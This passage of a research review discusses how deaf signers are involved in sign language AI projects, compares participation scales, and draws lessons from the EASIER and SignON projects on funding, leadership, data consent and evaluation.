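Researchers may also publish their work with users separately from the resulting technology. *Deriving socio-technical good practices for automatic sign language processing systems*, by Prietch, Sánchez and Guerrero García, describes workshops in which members of a Deaf community acted as co-designers. A survey of translation models would probably miss a paper like this because its main result is a set of practices rather than a model.

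#### Datasets and the decisions behind them

Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, examined how hearing researchers' priorities have shaped the field. All five authors are deaf or hard of hearing. They searched for computer science preprints from January 2021 to November 2023 and ended up with 101 papers, mostly on recognising or translating signs. Two people coded each paper and a third settled disagreements. This procedure would have prevented many of the problems described above.

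They coded the papers' motivations, datasets and models, not the participation of users. Their results therefore cannot confirm the ratings, but they do show what kinds of decisions researchers made:

- **Purpose.** In 64 of the 101 papers, the main motivation was to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Few researchers studied sign languages for their own sake.
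- **Data.** Of 60 papers on continuous signing, 41 used one or more of three datasets that contain only interpreters. Deaf viewers have had trouble understanding interpreters in some of the same broadcasts.
- **Contributors.** Of 43 public datasets, 12 came without any information about who had signed.
- **Labels.** Half the papers used glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. One popular dataset gives the ASL signs for "present" in the sense of a gift and "present" in the sense of time the same gloss, because the English words are the same.

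Most signers would notice immediately that two different signs had the same label. Desai and colleagues argue that such choices persist because hearing researchers, many of whom cannot sign, choose what is convenient or seems important to them. This is plausible, but convenience alone may explain much of it. Once everybody reports results on the same dataset, a newcomer who uses a better one, whether deaf or hearing, has no earlier results to compare theirs with.

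Desai and colleagues also criticize their own work. Two of them helped create ASL Citizen, a dataset of isolated signs from deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Its contributors copied a model signer's version of each sign instead of giving their own, much as the fourteen signers in Korea had done. Deaf researchers can evidently face the same pressure for tidy data as everyone else. In the group's experience, other researchers often invite deaf researchers to join a project only when the idea, the team and most of the research are in place.

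### Papers since 2022

Nobody seems to have rated a comparable set of newer papers on the involvement scale, so it is unknown whether the distribution has changed. The available evidence comes from surveys, criticism and individual projects.

Surveys can cover work that researchers left out of their papers, which the ratings miss. In 2025, Kamikubo and colleagues surveyed people who work in machine learning. According to A11y Paradise's *Sign Language and Technology*, many respondents with experience in sign language processing had never collaborated with a deaf signer, and 74% wrongly believed that ASL was universal. It seems that page limits are not the only reason many papers don't mention signers.

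Funding has not changed much either, according to *Deaf in AI* (2025). Funders still support many projects without a deaf principal investigator, including some that emphasise co-creation, and the number of AI projects is growing much faster than the number of deaf researchers. *SIGNPAL* (Tanha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the literature still concentrates on algorithm performance, with little usability testing.

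But some recent evaluations are much better than most of those in the 111 papers. *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation via Streaming Conformer-Transformer and Resampling Hook* (2025) reports an evaluation with 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing adults, aged 19 to 56, and five certified interpreters, all recruited through community organisations in four American cities. The evaluation covered trust, usability and the effort of correcting the output, as well as the accuracy of single sentences.

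In the evaluation of *SignGPT* (2026), twelve Deaf ASL users rated signed answers to 1,000 questions over a month, without knowing which system had produced which answer. Three people rated the answers to each question, so it is possible to check how much they agreed. All twelve were between 20 and 30 years old and had used ASL for at least ten years, so the ratings may not reflect the needs of older people or recent learners.

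Taken alone, these evaluations would put both projects at level 1, since they show deaf people judging a system but not deciding what it should do. A third recent project, *SeRV* (2026), is harder to rate. Five unpaid "professional ASL signers" compared avatars on 20 sequences, but that description could refer to deaf signers or to hearing interpreters, and the rating depends on which they were. If they were all hearing, the evaluation would not raise the project above level -1.

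## How other scales rank the same activities

The involvement scale ranks supplying data below giving an opinion, but a scale from Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ranks it above. Other scales use the same words in different senses or leave out data work. A team can therefore make a project sound more participatory by picking another scale, without changing the project.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues observe in *Power to the People?* (2022) that it is still unclear what meaningful participation in AI involves and what people expect it to achieve. The scales are partly attempts to answer these questions, but their creators were addressing different problems.

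### What each scale orders

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, order participation by how much say people have in the design of an AI system. They drew on nine traditions, including participatory design, theories of deliberation, and social choice theory, which combines people's preferences mathematically. Their framework has four modes:

- **Consult:** people express preferences, for instance by ranking options.
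- **Include:** they deliberate about options that somebody else has defined.
- **Collaborate:** they help to create the options.
- **Own:** they shape the process as well as its outcome.

Delgado and colleagues give a project a separate mode for each of four questions: why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. This reveals a common problem, in which the form of participation looks like collaboration but little is open to discussion. For example, a company might hold ten workshops with the same deaf participants but let them discuss only the colour of the buttons.

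The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2021) covers decisions about data, such as who may use it and for what. Its five levels are inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Data Ethics Club's *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2022), a reading group's notes on the report, reproduces the promise attached to each level. At the lowest level, an organisation promises to keep people informed about how it governs their data. At the next, it also promises to listen to their concerns and respond.

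The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing AI systems, has four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. It lists typical methods for each level and how much agency people have. Consulting uses surveys or short interviews and gives people low agency, while partnering uses focus groups and gives them moderate agency. In official British guidance, the Ministry of Justice's *Stakeholder Engagement Booklet* contains a very similar table, and *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024) uses the same four levels and credits a workbook for local councillors.

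Nesta's scale (Berditchevskaia et al., 2021) runs from consultation through contribution and collaboration to co-creation. It ranks activities mostly by how closely they are tied to building the system. Consultation, such as a poll, happens outside development and may not affect it. Contribution means completing one task that development requires, such as collecting data, labelling it or checking the output. Collaboration usually extends over several stages of development. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats these definitions.

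*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) presents the newest of these scales, meant for companies and regulators whose decisions affect millions of people. The scale measures how far an organisation has handed a particular kind of decision to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. The idea of numbered levels comes partly from self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the car.

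- **L0:** the organisation decides alone.
- **L1:** a democratic process makes recommendations, which the organisation interprets as it likes.
- **L2:** the process produces a finished decision. The organisation must carry it out unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** the decision is binding, as long as it is feasible.
- **L4:** the organisation commits itself to starting a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as the planned release of a model.
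- **L5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

The step from L1 to L2 is easier to check than the step from level 1 to level 2 of the involvement scale, because an outsider can find out whether a company published its grounds for a veto before it knew the result. On the involvement scale, a rater has to judge whether researchers took advice seriously.

The table places seven activities on all six scales. The placements are approximate because the scales define levels but don't include ratings for these activities.

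| Activity | Lepp and colleagues | Delgado and colleagues | Ada Lovelace Institute (if about data) | Nesta | Human rights framework | Ovadya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers receive a newsletter about the project | -1 | None | Inform | None | Inform | L0 |
| Signers record or label sentences | 0 | None | None | Contribution | None | L0 |
| The same signers also grade the finished translations | 1 | Consult | None | Contribution | Consult | L0 |
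| A national deaf association advises, and the team takes it seriously | 2 | Consult or include | Consult or involve | Consultation | Consult | L1 at most |
| A citizens' assembly recommends rules, and the company decides | 1 or 2 | Include | Consult or involve | Consultation | Empower | L1 |
| Signers and engineers decide together what to build | 3 | Collaborate | Collaborate | Collaboration or co-creation | Partner | No exact match |
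| A signers' organisation runs the project and hires engineers | Outside the scale | Own | Empower | Co-creation | Empower | Outside the scale |

The citizens' assembly is at the bottom of Nesta's scale, because deliberation takes place outside development, and at the top of the human rights framework, which lists assemblies among the methods of empowerment. But the framework also says that empowered people act as decision-makers, which the members of this assembly do not. Translating a rating from one scale to another therefore requires knowing who could change which decision, because the name of the method is not a reliable guide.

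For a project with one identifiable community, the involvement scale or the modes of Delgado and colleagues usually work best. The modes are better when participation varies between parts of the project, and the involvement scale when some projects involve nobody, since it has levels for that. The Ada Lovelace Institute's levels suit an organisation that already holds people's data, while those of Ovadya and colleagues suit general rules for a widely used system. Nesta's categories help in planning who does what, but they are a poor guide to who is in charge.

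### The rank of data work

In one passage, Lepp and colleagues put data-only involvement at level 2 instead of 0, and there may be a reason for it. They summarise level 2 of the original framework as active participation without influence on major decisions, and a signer who spends a week being filmed is certainly active.

The two ranks differ because they rest on different ideas of participation. The signer in front of the camera participates more than somebody who answers a poll if participation means effort towards the finished system, but may not participate at all if it means power over the system.

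There is a good case for ordering the activities by effort. A translation system cannot exist without its recordings, but a company can hold a consultation and then build what it would have built anyway. Ranking data work at the bottom may also encourage researchers to treat it as unimportant and pay little for it.

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this work "participation as work" and show how much of it goes unnoticed. Photographers and online workers made ImageNet, the labelled image collection behind much of modern image recognition. People train systems when they solve picture puzzles to log in to websites, and drivers produce traffic data by using a map. Some apps that supposedly used AI to read receipts relied on people to type in the figures. Sloane and colleagues note that much of this work is done without consent,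 acknowledgement or pay. They want developers to ask for consent, offer a way to opt out, and pay those who agree.

However, they do not consider such work an advanced form of participation. They describe it as designing *for* people, whereas "participation as justice" is a long-term partnership in which developers design *with* people. Their argument supports better treatment of data workers but not a higher rank for data work.

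The case for ordering the levels by power is that effort and control can vary independently. If the fourteen deaf signers in the Korean emergency project had recorded twice as many videos, they would have done twice the work and still had no say over any of the sentences. On a scale of effort, a team could raise its rating by demanding more work from people, which would defeat the scale's purpose.

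This ordering is weakest at the step from level 0 to level 1. Researchers at level 1 do not have to act on the opinions they collect, so an evaluator may have no more power than a data worker, and some data workers have more power than evaluators. For example, the native signers in the Irish flight project got the place names changed, and an annotator who decides whether two movements count as the same sign may influence a system more than a volunteer who rates it.

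Ranking by power is still better for judging a claim that a system was co-created, because the claim is about who made the decisions. A rater can record details of the labour beside the level, including hours, pay, consent and credit, so that good pay for a recording session is recognised but not mistaken for a share in decisions.

The boundary between data work and evaluation is harder to draw for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, workers pick the better of two answers. The developer uses their choices to train the model, so each choice is both an evaluation and a piece of data. A literal reading of the entry test would put these workers at level 1.

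*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) rates the method as "consult" on all four questions from Delgado and colleagues. The developer decides what counts as a good answer, and workers can only choose between two outputs. Even "consult" seems generous when workers are applying the developer's instructions, since nobody is asking for their own opinion. The paper leaves ordinary data work out of its review and cites earlier research that found such work "nominal and extractive".

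### What reviewers found with other scales

Delgado and colleagues applied their framework to 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. Two of the researchers coded the papers and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Question | Findings in 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | All 80 wanted to improve the user experience, and 52 wanted to match the system to people's preferences or values. Eight let people shape its scope and purpose. |
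| What is on the table? | The user interface in all 80, and aspects of the model, such as its features or objectives, in eight. Whether to use AI at all in none. |
| Who is involved? | Project leaders chose the participants in 74. Six worked through relationships with community groups, and three involved community members throughout. |
| What form does it take? | 68 collected preferences or values, for instance through surveys and interviews. Of these, 57 met the participants only once. |

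These papers were by people who considered their work participatory. They involved people more often than the 111 papers on sign language translation did, but only about one in ten let participants influence the purpose of the system or the model itself. This suggests that shared decisions are rare outside sign language research too.

The zero for rejecting AI is weak evidence that this never happens. Delgado and colleagues searched for papers that described the design of an AI system, and a team whose participants had persuaded it not to use AI would probably not have written one.

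They also invited 23 of the papers' authors to an interview, and 12 agreed. Most of the obstacles these researchers described came from their organisations. Participants could discuss how a system would use AI but seldom whether it should. Academics needed quick publications, and people in companies had to justify participation in terms of management targets. One interviewee admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". Another regretted starting with people who were easy to contact and leaving out the group the team most wanted to help.

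Many teams used substitutes for the people affected. Actors played patients in a project on a health counselling chatbot, and teachers played children in an educational project. Other teams relied on design researchers to pass on what participants had said, or trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote for them. An interviewee who had tried such a model for allocating resources found that participants' priorities changed while they were stating them. Many began by favouring their own area and later gave more weight to things like poverty.

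Ratings are hard to translate between scales when a project uses substitutes for its intended users. Actors who play patients are not intended users, so on the involvement scale they leave a project at level -1, as hearing beginners did for DeepASL. Delgado and colleagues criticise the practice, but their lowest mode is "consult", and they have no lower one for a project that consulted substitutes instead of users.

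#### Higher ratings for scenario methods

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) used the same four modes and obtained higher ratings. It reviewed 59 works, published between 2015 and early 2025, in which researchers used stories about possible futures to explore new technologies, but only 21 of these works were mainly about AI.

| Mode | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
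| No participation | 3 | 5% |
| Consult | 21 | 36% |
| Include | 13 | 22% |
| Collaborate | 17 | 29% |
| Own | 5 | 8% |

In one of the five works at the "own" level, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they would like to see there. In another, young Black adults designed futures they had imagined themselves.

Barnett and colleagues rated control over the scenarios, and a story about a future energy system is much easier to hand over than the system itself. The participants may have fully controlled the story without having any influence on what anyone built afterwards. The ratings therefore don't show that these researchers were more willing to share power.

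The definitions also differ. Delgado and colleagues give deliberation about predefined policy options as an example of "include", while Barnett and colleagues give it as an example of "consult". Barnett and colleagues count an equal partnership as "own", the top mode, whereas Delgado and colleagues illustrate that mode with Arnstein's citizen control. The two teams could therefore rate the same work one mode apart, even though they use the same four terms.

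### One order or several dimensions

Some scholars object to ranking participation at all. Kelty, Panofsky and colleagues (2015), in *Seven Dimensions of Contemporary Participation Disentangled*, argue that treating it as one-dimensional lets people pick out one aspect and present it as the whole. They derived seven dimensions from the literature and illustrated them with 102 cases, mostly online projects and services:

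1. Participants learn something valuable.
2. They help set goals as well as carry out tasks.
3. They control or own the resources they produce.
4. They can leave without penalty and take their resources with them.
5. They can speak back and influence the outcome.
6. They can see evidence of what their participation achieved.
7. They feel part of a group.

A case can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. Kelty and colleagues cite Facebook as weak on the ability to leave, since users cannot easily take what they have built there with them. They also warn against confusing participation with diversity. They consider Wikipedia more participatory than Facebook, even though Facebook's users are more diverse.

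The objection has some force for data work. Suppose one project pays signers to make recordings, which they own and can withdraw at any time, but gives them no say in its goals. Another lets signers vote on the goals but keeps their recordings forever. The involvement scale ranks the second project higher, but a signer who worries about what a company might do with videos of their face could reasonably prefer the first.

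One reply is that a scale can order one dimension without covering the rest. Kelty and colleagues describe cases as strong or weak on each dimension, so they accept that each has an order. Ovadya and colleagues use their levels to measure only the transfer of power. They judge the quality of the process separately, for example by whether participants were representative and well informed. They warn that moving to a higher level with a poor process can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

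They place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, which are binding, but at L1 for its advice on general policy. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, unlike the board, but they are also at L1 because they only inform the company's decisions. An overall verdict on whether Meta's governance is "participatory" would hide most of these differences.

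The reply works less well for the involvement scale, because some of its levels mix dimensions. The entry test for level 2 depends on the kind of partner, and level 4 is defined by breadth, scope and growth as well as depth. A project at level 4c therefore differs from one at level 3 in more than depth. The order is clearest from level 1 to level 3, where the definitions are almost entirely about who decides.

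A simple order also has a practical advantage. A reviewer who rated seven dimensions at six stages would have 42 entries and no obvious way to compare two projects. *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data driven projects* notes that Kelty and colleagues do not focus on recommendations, and it is hard to tell from seven separate ratings what a team should change first.

*An introduction to radical participatory design* (Udoewa, 2022) places projects on three axes: who initiates, who participates and who leads. Each axis runs from the community at one end to professional designers at the other. Te Hiku Media, which does not fit on the involvement scale, is close to the community end of all three, though it has some outside help.

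Udoewa is also much stricter about what counts as participation. People who answer interview questions or test a prototype do not count, because they are not on the design team. Even a team that invites community members to every workshop achieves only partial participation if the designers meet separately in between to interpret the results and choose the next step. By this standard, nothing at level 1 would count. That seems too strict for a general measure, since it treats a system that deaf people have tested the same as one they have never seen. But his point about the meetings between workshops is good, and few papers report who attended them.

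### The participatory ceiling in foundation models

All these scales work best when a team knows what it is building and for whom. But a company trains a foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, on an enormous amount of data, and other people then adapt it to purposes the company may never have considered. Suresh and colleagues argue that this creates a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape the model itself.

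They rated the main ways in which developers have sought outside input, using the modes of Delgado and colleagues:

- **Human feedback on answers** is at "consult" throughout, as described above.
- **Public rule-making** is at "include" for its goals and participants, but at "consult" for what is on the table and how people take part. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a model and voted on them. They had no say in what else the model learned from or what anyone used it for.
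- **Red teaming**, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, is between "consult" and "include". The experts may discuss their findings with the developer, who decides what to do about them.
- **Work with particular groups**, such as maternal health workers or disabled people, is mostly at "include". It usually ends in guidelines that the developer is free to ignore.

Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. First, a few large companies control most of these models and have little incentive to share decisions, since they answer to shareholders and a partnership with a community group can expose them to criticism. Second, participation depends on local knowledge, while a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom, but she would find it much harder to say whether a model should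 prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions, because she does not know who will be talking to it or why.

The second reason matters more to the claim that the ceiling is inherent, because different laws or owners could change a company's incentives but could not give a general-purpose model a single community. Suresh and colleagues expect the same difficulty with open models and with models from universities or governments.

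#### Adding layers above the model

"Participation in the Age of Foundation Models" proposes moving most participation away from the foundation model and into two layers above it. In the middle layer, the "subfloor", organisations in one field share data, standards and tests. In the top layer, the "surface", people decide about a specific tool in a specific place.

One of their hypothetical cases is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. At the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to improve a shared speech recogniser, and list the errors most dangerous for their members. At the surface, the patients and staff of one clinic could decide whether they want the software at all. Because each clinic would decide for itself, the patient organisations would not have to guess what suits it, and the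 clinic could rely on their tests instead of repeating them.

The layers could also put pressure on the developer. In another case, journalists and publishers act through a union to demand payment for articles used in training, or their removal. A single writer has little chance of achieving either.

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several problems. When something goes wrong, the people at each layer can blame another layer. A subfloor that covers too much, such as the whole English language, would be as remote as the company it was meant to balance. Some of the work would fall on people who already have too little time and money. A clinic can refuse a tool, but neither the clinic nor the subfloor can easily fix a fault in the underlying model.

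Suresh and colleagues discussed the cases with experts in each field and offered them as starting points for trials. The nearest working example in this field, Te Hiku Media, is older than the proposal. Its shared language tools are roughly what a subfloor would provide, but Te Hiku trains its own models and so avoids much of the dependence that the researchers worry about.

Foundation models have also had some public input. Anthropic first used the public's principles to train a research model, and Ovadya and colleagues report that it later used one of the clauses for a model it released. They rate the exercise as arguably L1, because nothing obliged the company to adopt the results. It could have been L2 if the criteria for accepting or rejecting principles had been fixed in advance, and L3 if the company had made a binding commitment.

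Ovadya and colleagues think participation in a general model can go beyond advice, because a representative group could make binding rules for it, much as a parliament makes laws for people in very different circumstances. Suresh and colleagues would probably answer that such a group cannot know enough about each place where people use the model.

Both can be right because they concern different participants. A binding vote would give the public as a whole real power over a model, but a random sample of 1,000 American adults would probably include few fluent signers of American Sign Language (ASL), if any. If the model translated ASL badly, people who had never noticed the problem would outvote them.

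## Choosing a level and reaching it

A team planning a project has to decide what level of user involvement it needs. Harder and colleagues thought a high level unnecessary in some fields, while Lepp and colleagues want sign language projects to aim for level 4. High levels cost money and take a lot of signers' time, so the choice should depend mainly on how the project could affect signers.

### When a lower level is enough

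Some technical questions do not require new participants. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a small neural network can match a larger one on an existing dataset of sign language recordings. Advice from signers would hardly change the experiment, and nobody will use the result directly. Level -1b is an accurate rating for such work, but the rating is not a reason to stop it. The engineer should still check that the people in the recordings agreed to this kind of use, and should avoid claiming that the network will help deaf people.

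A low level of involvement can also be the considerate choice. Signers are a small population, and Lepp and colleagues warn of research fatigue, which sets in when researchers keep asking the same people for help and those people see no benefit. De Meulder and colleagues add that much of the European research money currently goes to a few small countries, whose deaf communities may get more requests than they can handle. A team that wants to know what Flemish signers think of avatars should first read what those signers have already told other researchers.

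Desai and colleagues also doubt that every project should recruit a deaf collaborator. There are far more projects than deaf researchers, and a deaf researcher who declines a project may worry that it will harm the community.

Even so, a project should reach at least level 2 if deaf people will have to rely on the system, especially if it could replace interpreters, or if the funding bid promises co-creation. The project team should also decide jointly with deaf people where to use the system (level 3).

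The narrow projects in the 79 papers at level -1b may each be defensible, but together they form a field in which few people asked signers what to work on. Desai and colleagues therefore want deaf researchers to lead the field, which is different from requiring a deaf member on every team. If deaf researchers chose the main datasets and tests, an engineer could study a narrow question alone and still contribute to something signers wanted.

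### Better systems and the right to decide

One argument for deeper involvement is that it produces better systems, and a separate one is that people have a right to help decide about systems that affect them.

There is little evidence for the first. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls deaf collaboration and leadership essential for technology that meets the community's needs, but does not test this. Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto write that leaving users out of the early phases lowers the quality of the technology, but they counted participants and did not compare systems. A proper test would compare systems built by two teams with similar budgets and data, only one of which shared its decisions with signers. The evaluators would not know which team had built which system.

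There is better evidence that engineers and signers want different things. Kamikubo, Glasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, surveyed 35 machine learning practitioners and ten deaf or hard-of-hearing users of ASL. Nine of the ten signers prioritized real-time translation from signing into speech or text. The practitioners most often chose sign language understanding, including grammar and vocabulary (57%), but only one signer chose it. Engineers working alone could easily choose a topic that few signers consider urgent.

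The survey included only ten signers, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 23% of deaf adults in the United States. Good translation may also require research on grammar. The survey therefore supports asking signers about priorities, but it does not show that following their advice leads to a better product.

Kamikubo and colleagues also tested what the practitioners knew about deaf people. Only 40% knew that most deaf people who sign are bilingual, while 74% correctly answered that ASL is not universal. A11y Paradise reverses the second result, reporting that 74% believed ASL was universal. Practitioners with experience in sign language processing did not score significantly better than the others, although the groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

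The argument from rights does not depend on such findings. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, trace it to the democratic right that early participatory design recognised for workers. Venade (2025), in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, applies a similar idea to deaf communities, treating them as right-holders who can choose their own tools. The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) commissioned and published Venade's report.

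The two arguments can lead to different conclusions. Suppose hearing engineers built an excellent signing avatar without consulting anyone, and a hospital then used it instead of interpreters. Someone who cared only about quality would have little to object to, but someone who believed in a right to decide would object that deaf patients had no say in losing their interpreters.

This right matters most when a system changes the services people receive, and very little when an engineer compares two networks. It includes the right to refuse, so a team that accepts it must be prepared to abandon its idea. Elmqvist and colleagues also mention a more practical benefit, which a manager could value without believing in such a right. Workers who had influence over new technology resisted it less.

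### Before the funding bid

Lepp and colleagues list ten proposals for reaching level 4, although their conclusion counts nine:

1. Define groups A and B, and adjust them as the project develops.
2. Rate the project regularly.
3. Talk to signers while the idea is still forming, and build a network that includes deaf researchers and national associations.
4. Give deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers active roles in strategic positions.
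5. Agree on common goals that benefit everyone.
6. Settle how the partners will communicate, and include interpreters in the first budget.
7. Expand breadth, depth and scope over time.
8. Obtain ethical approval, respect privacy and withdrawals, and watch for research fatigue.
9. Welcome changes.
10. Keep assessing progress, so that expectations stay realistic.

The proposals are sensible but brief, and some conflict in practice. For instance, expanding participation can increase fatigue. Partners in two European projects, EASIER and SignON, tried to follow similar advice. Both projects ran from January 2021 to December 2023 and aimed to build mobile apps that translate between several signed and spoken languages. EASIER had 14 partners and a grant of €4 million, and SignON had 17 partners and €5.6 million. De Meulder and colleagues describe both projects from the perspective of EUD, for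 which two of the three authors worked.

The European Commission had already made the most important decision when its 2018 funding call asked for mobile translation apps. The call also required cooperation with end users. Deaf organisations could influence what the apps would be used for, but no bidder could propose spending the money on more interpreters instead.

EUD expected the projects to go ahead with or without it, so it decided to take part. It had only one staff member for project work but joined 13 bids, two of which received funding. It declined others that seemed tokenistic or came from partners who would not accept feedback. Several proposed automatic translation for broadcasting, which deaf organisations had expressly resisted.

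Joining early gave EUD more influence. SignON's future partners met six months before the deadline, whereas most consortia involved EUD only in the last few months. EUD found that preparatory meetings and informal calls greatly improved its chances of shaping the work plan. In both successful bids, it helped write the plans for the user involvement it would later lead.

A first meeting should leave room to question the project itself. Kamikubo and colleagues tried one way to do this in eight two-hour online sessions. In each, a deaf ASL expert and a machine learning expert planned an imaginary project with the help of interpreters and two facilitators, one deaf and one hearing. The pair wrote down questions instead of solutions, voted for the most important questions and discussed them.

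The 16 participants produced 150 questions. Six of the eight ASL experts and three of the machine learning experts asked about the motivation for the project. Four ASL experts but only one machine learning expert asked about benefits and ethics. The machine learning experts were more interested in defining the task and its use cases, though one did ask, "Why do we need AI for this?" Kamikubo and colleagues have published the questions by theme, so other teams can use them as an agenda. The study covered only the first steps of imaginary projects, so it is still unknown whether the questions would change what a real team builds.

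### Paying for access and time

Teams need interpreters at planning meetings, before they have won a grant to pay for them. EUD paid for the interpreters itself, and 11 of its 13 bids failed. Few small deaf organisations could afford this, so those with the least money are the least likely to influence a project's goals. The university leading a bid could cover the cost, or funders could offer small planning grants.

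The two projects later handled access differently. In EASIER, EUD had its own accessibility budget and booked its own interpreters. In SignON, the host of a meeting usually paid for interpreters. This worked less well because the partners used different sign languages. EUD often booked Flemish Sign Language interpreters, who suited the two Belgian deaf organisations but not the Irish or Dutch deaf partners.

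De Meulder and colleagues also distinguish the cost of interpreters at meetings from the cost of translating research materials and publicity. Some partners tried to pass unplanned translation costs on to EUD, although most found their own solutions. Separate budget lines would make such disputes less likely.

Pay for participants was uneven. EASIER paid the people who evaluated its technology, but not those in its first focus groups. SignON did not pay the audiences at its public events, and neither project paid its advisory board. In the survey by Kamikubo and colleagues, six of the ten signers considered pay a strong motivation for joining a project, and nine considered the project's impact on society a strong motivation. Many signers might therefore work unpaid on a project they believed in, which would make them easy to exploit.

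### Who leads

Hearing academics led both projects, and neither had a deaf academic as a principal investigator. EUD led the work on user involvement in both. VGTC, the deaf-led partner in SignBuddy, led SignON's communications. No other partner had deaf staff in leadership roles.

EUD also influenced work outside its own area, taking part in ten of EASIER's eleven other work packages and six of SignON's nine. Still, deaf organisations mainly led the parts of the projects that dealt with deaf people, and hearing researchers led the rest. EUD also had to speak for many people at once. Deaf communities had harshly criticised some partners, who sometimes prioritised EUD's opinion even when other deaf people were in the room. EUD refused to advise on how a non-binary avatar should look because it felt unable to speak for non-binary deaf people.

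In MultiLingual's *Project SignON*, EUD's Davy Van Landuyt argues that deaf people need to lead the research, not just be included in it. Desai and colleagues likewise want hearing researchers to support deaf-led work instead of setting the agenda. Kamikubo and colleagues also support deaf leadership, but they do not want to transfer all accountability to deaf researchers, and they emphasise that both sides should learn from each other.

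Few deaf people have had access to training in AI. Kamikubo and colleagues wanted to recruit ASL experts with direct AI expertise but considered this virtually impossible. But leading a project does not necessarily require that expertise. Hearing professors have led sign language projects without being able to sign, so a deaf linguist could lead one without being able to train a neural network. De Meulder and colleagues want every such project to help increase the number of deaf researchers. A funder could check this by asking how many deaf people the project will train and what jobs they will have afterwards.

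### Data terms

A video of someone signing shows their face, and Boston University points out that researchers cannot remove a signer's identity as they would delete a name from a form. Signers therefore need to know what will happen to their recordings. Venade's ethical framework includes these conditions:

- Signers give informed consent before recording, and developers ask again before using the data for a new purpose.
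- Developers obtain separate written permission before an avatar copies a person's face or signing style.
- Pay reflects how long and how widely developers use the data.

The first condition is hard to reconcile with open data. Two smaller projects that grew out of SignON produced datasets with Creative Commons licences (Shterionov, Vandeghinste and colleagues, 2024, *SignON*). These licences have the same drawback as Masakhane's open release, because people can reuse the videos without asking the signers. Signers should help choose the licence before they are recorded, because nobody can recall every copy of a public video.

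Consent can be a problem within the team too. Some hearing colleagues in EASIER and SignON pressured deaf partners to contribute data themselves. An employee may find it hard to refuse, so a team should not assume that its deaf staff will provide signing data.

Focus groups raise another privacy problem, since members of a deaf community often know each other. In one group, a participant had moved to a country with very few deaf foreigners and would have been easy to recognise. EASIER kept the report on its first focus groups confidential because the quotations could have identified people. This protected the participants, but later teams could not read the report and might ask the same questions again. A short public summary without quotations or personal details might have avoided both problems.

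### Users in model development

Lepp, Shterionov and De Sisto base their suggested short cycles of training and validation on interactive machine learning, where people repeatedly correct a model and see the effect. They have not yet tested the idea for sign language translation.

For an app at a hospital reception desk, one cycle could work like this:

1. Engineers train a model on a few hundred sentences.
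2. Several signers try it and mark the errors, distinguishing clumsy translations from dangerous ones.
3. Signers and engineers decide what to fix first. They might record more examples, add information about the face or remove a topic that is too risky.
4. Engineers retrain the model, and the signers test it again.

Users can take part in the third step without writing code. The survey by Kamikubo and colleagues suggests that signers would make some choices differently from engineers. Both groups considered accuracy most important for recognising single signs, but signers ranked speed third and practitioners ranked it last. Signers also rated changes in body posture as more important than practitioners did, at 4.7 on average compared with 3.9. That difference could affect which parts of a video the engineers use to train the model.

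Short cycles take up more of the signers' time, and engineers may end up with a system that works well only for the people who keep testing it. A paid panel with changing members would help, as long as other signers carry out the final evaluation.

This approach is most realistic for systems that developers adapt from an existing foundation model, where Elmqvist and colleagues also see the most room for participation.

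### Evaluation

EASIER planned two rounds of user evaluation, halfway through its second and third years. In the first, focus groups discussed examples of the app, the avatar and early translations. In the second, participants also completed surveys about the app and the avatar, while sign language translation professionals assessed the translations. The feedback helped the developers improve the avatar's mouth movements and the steps for using the app.

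SignON held many community events but did not plan fixed occasions for showing users the technology during development. De Meulder and colleagues report that the events therefore mostly introduced people to the general idea and did not necessarily produce concrete feedback.

The two projects allow a rough comparison because they answered the same call in the same years and EUD led user involvement in both. The contrast suggests that scheduled prototype tests produce more useful feedback than events without them. It does not show that EASIER built the better system, and the difference in feedback may also reflect the projects' different partners, languages and technical goals.

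Developers may be reluctant to show unfinished work. Some partners refused to show "pose videos", which are essentially moving stick figures, because a deaf audience had disliked them in an earlier project. De Meulder and colleagues argue that even poor ratings are useful because they can show funders that it is too early to pay for a complete translation system. EUD advised its partners to tell participants that they were seeing work in progress.

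*Cripping AI* (2026) recommends basing evaluations on situations from deaf people's lives, such as watching the news or attending a lecture. The usual methods may also need changes. In a think-aloud test, for example, people comment while they use an app, which is awkward for signers because they need their hands for both. Mahajan, Boll and colleagues (2025) offer advice on this method, consent and interpreters.

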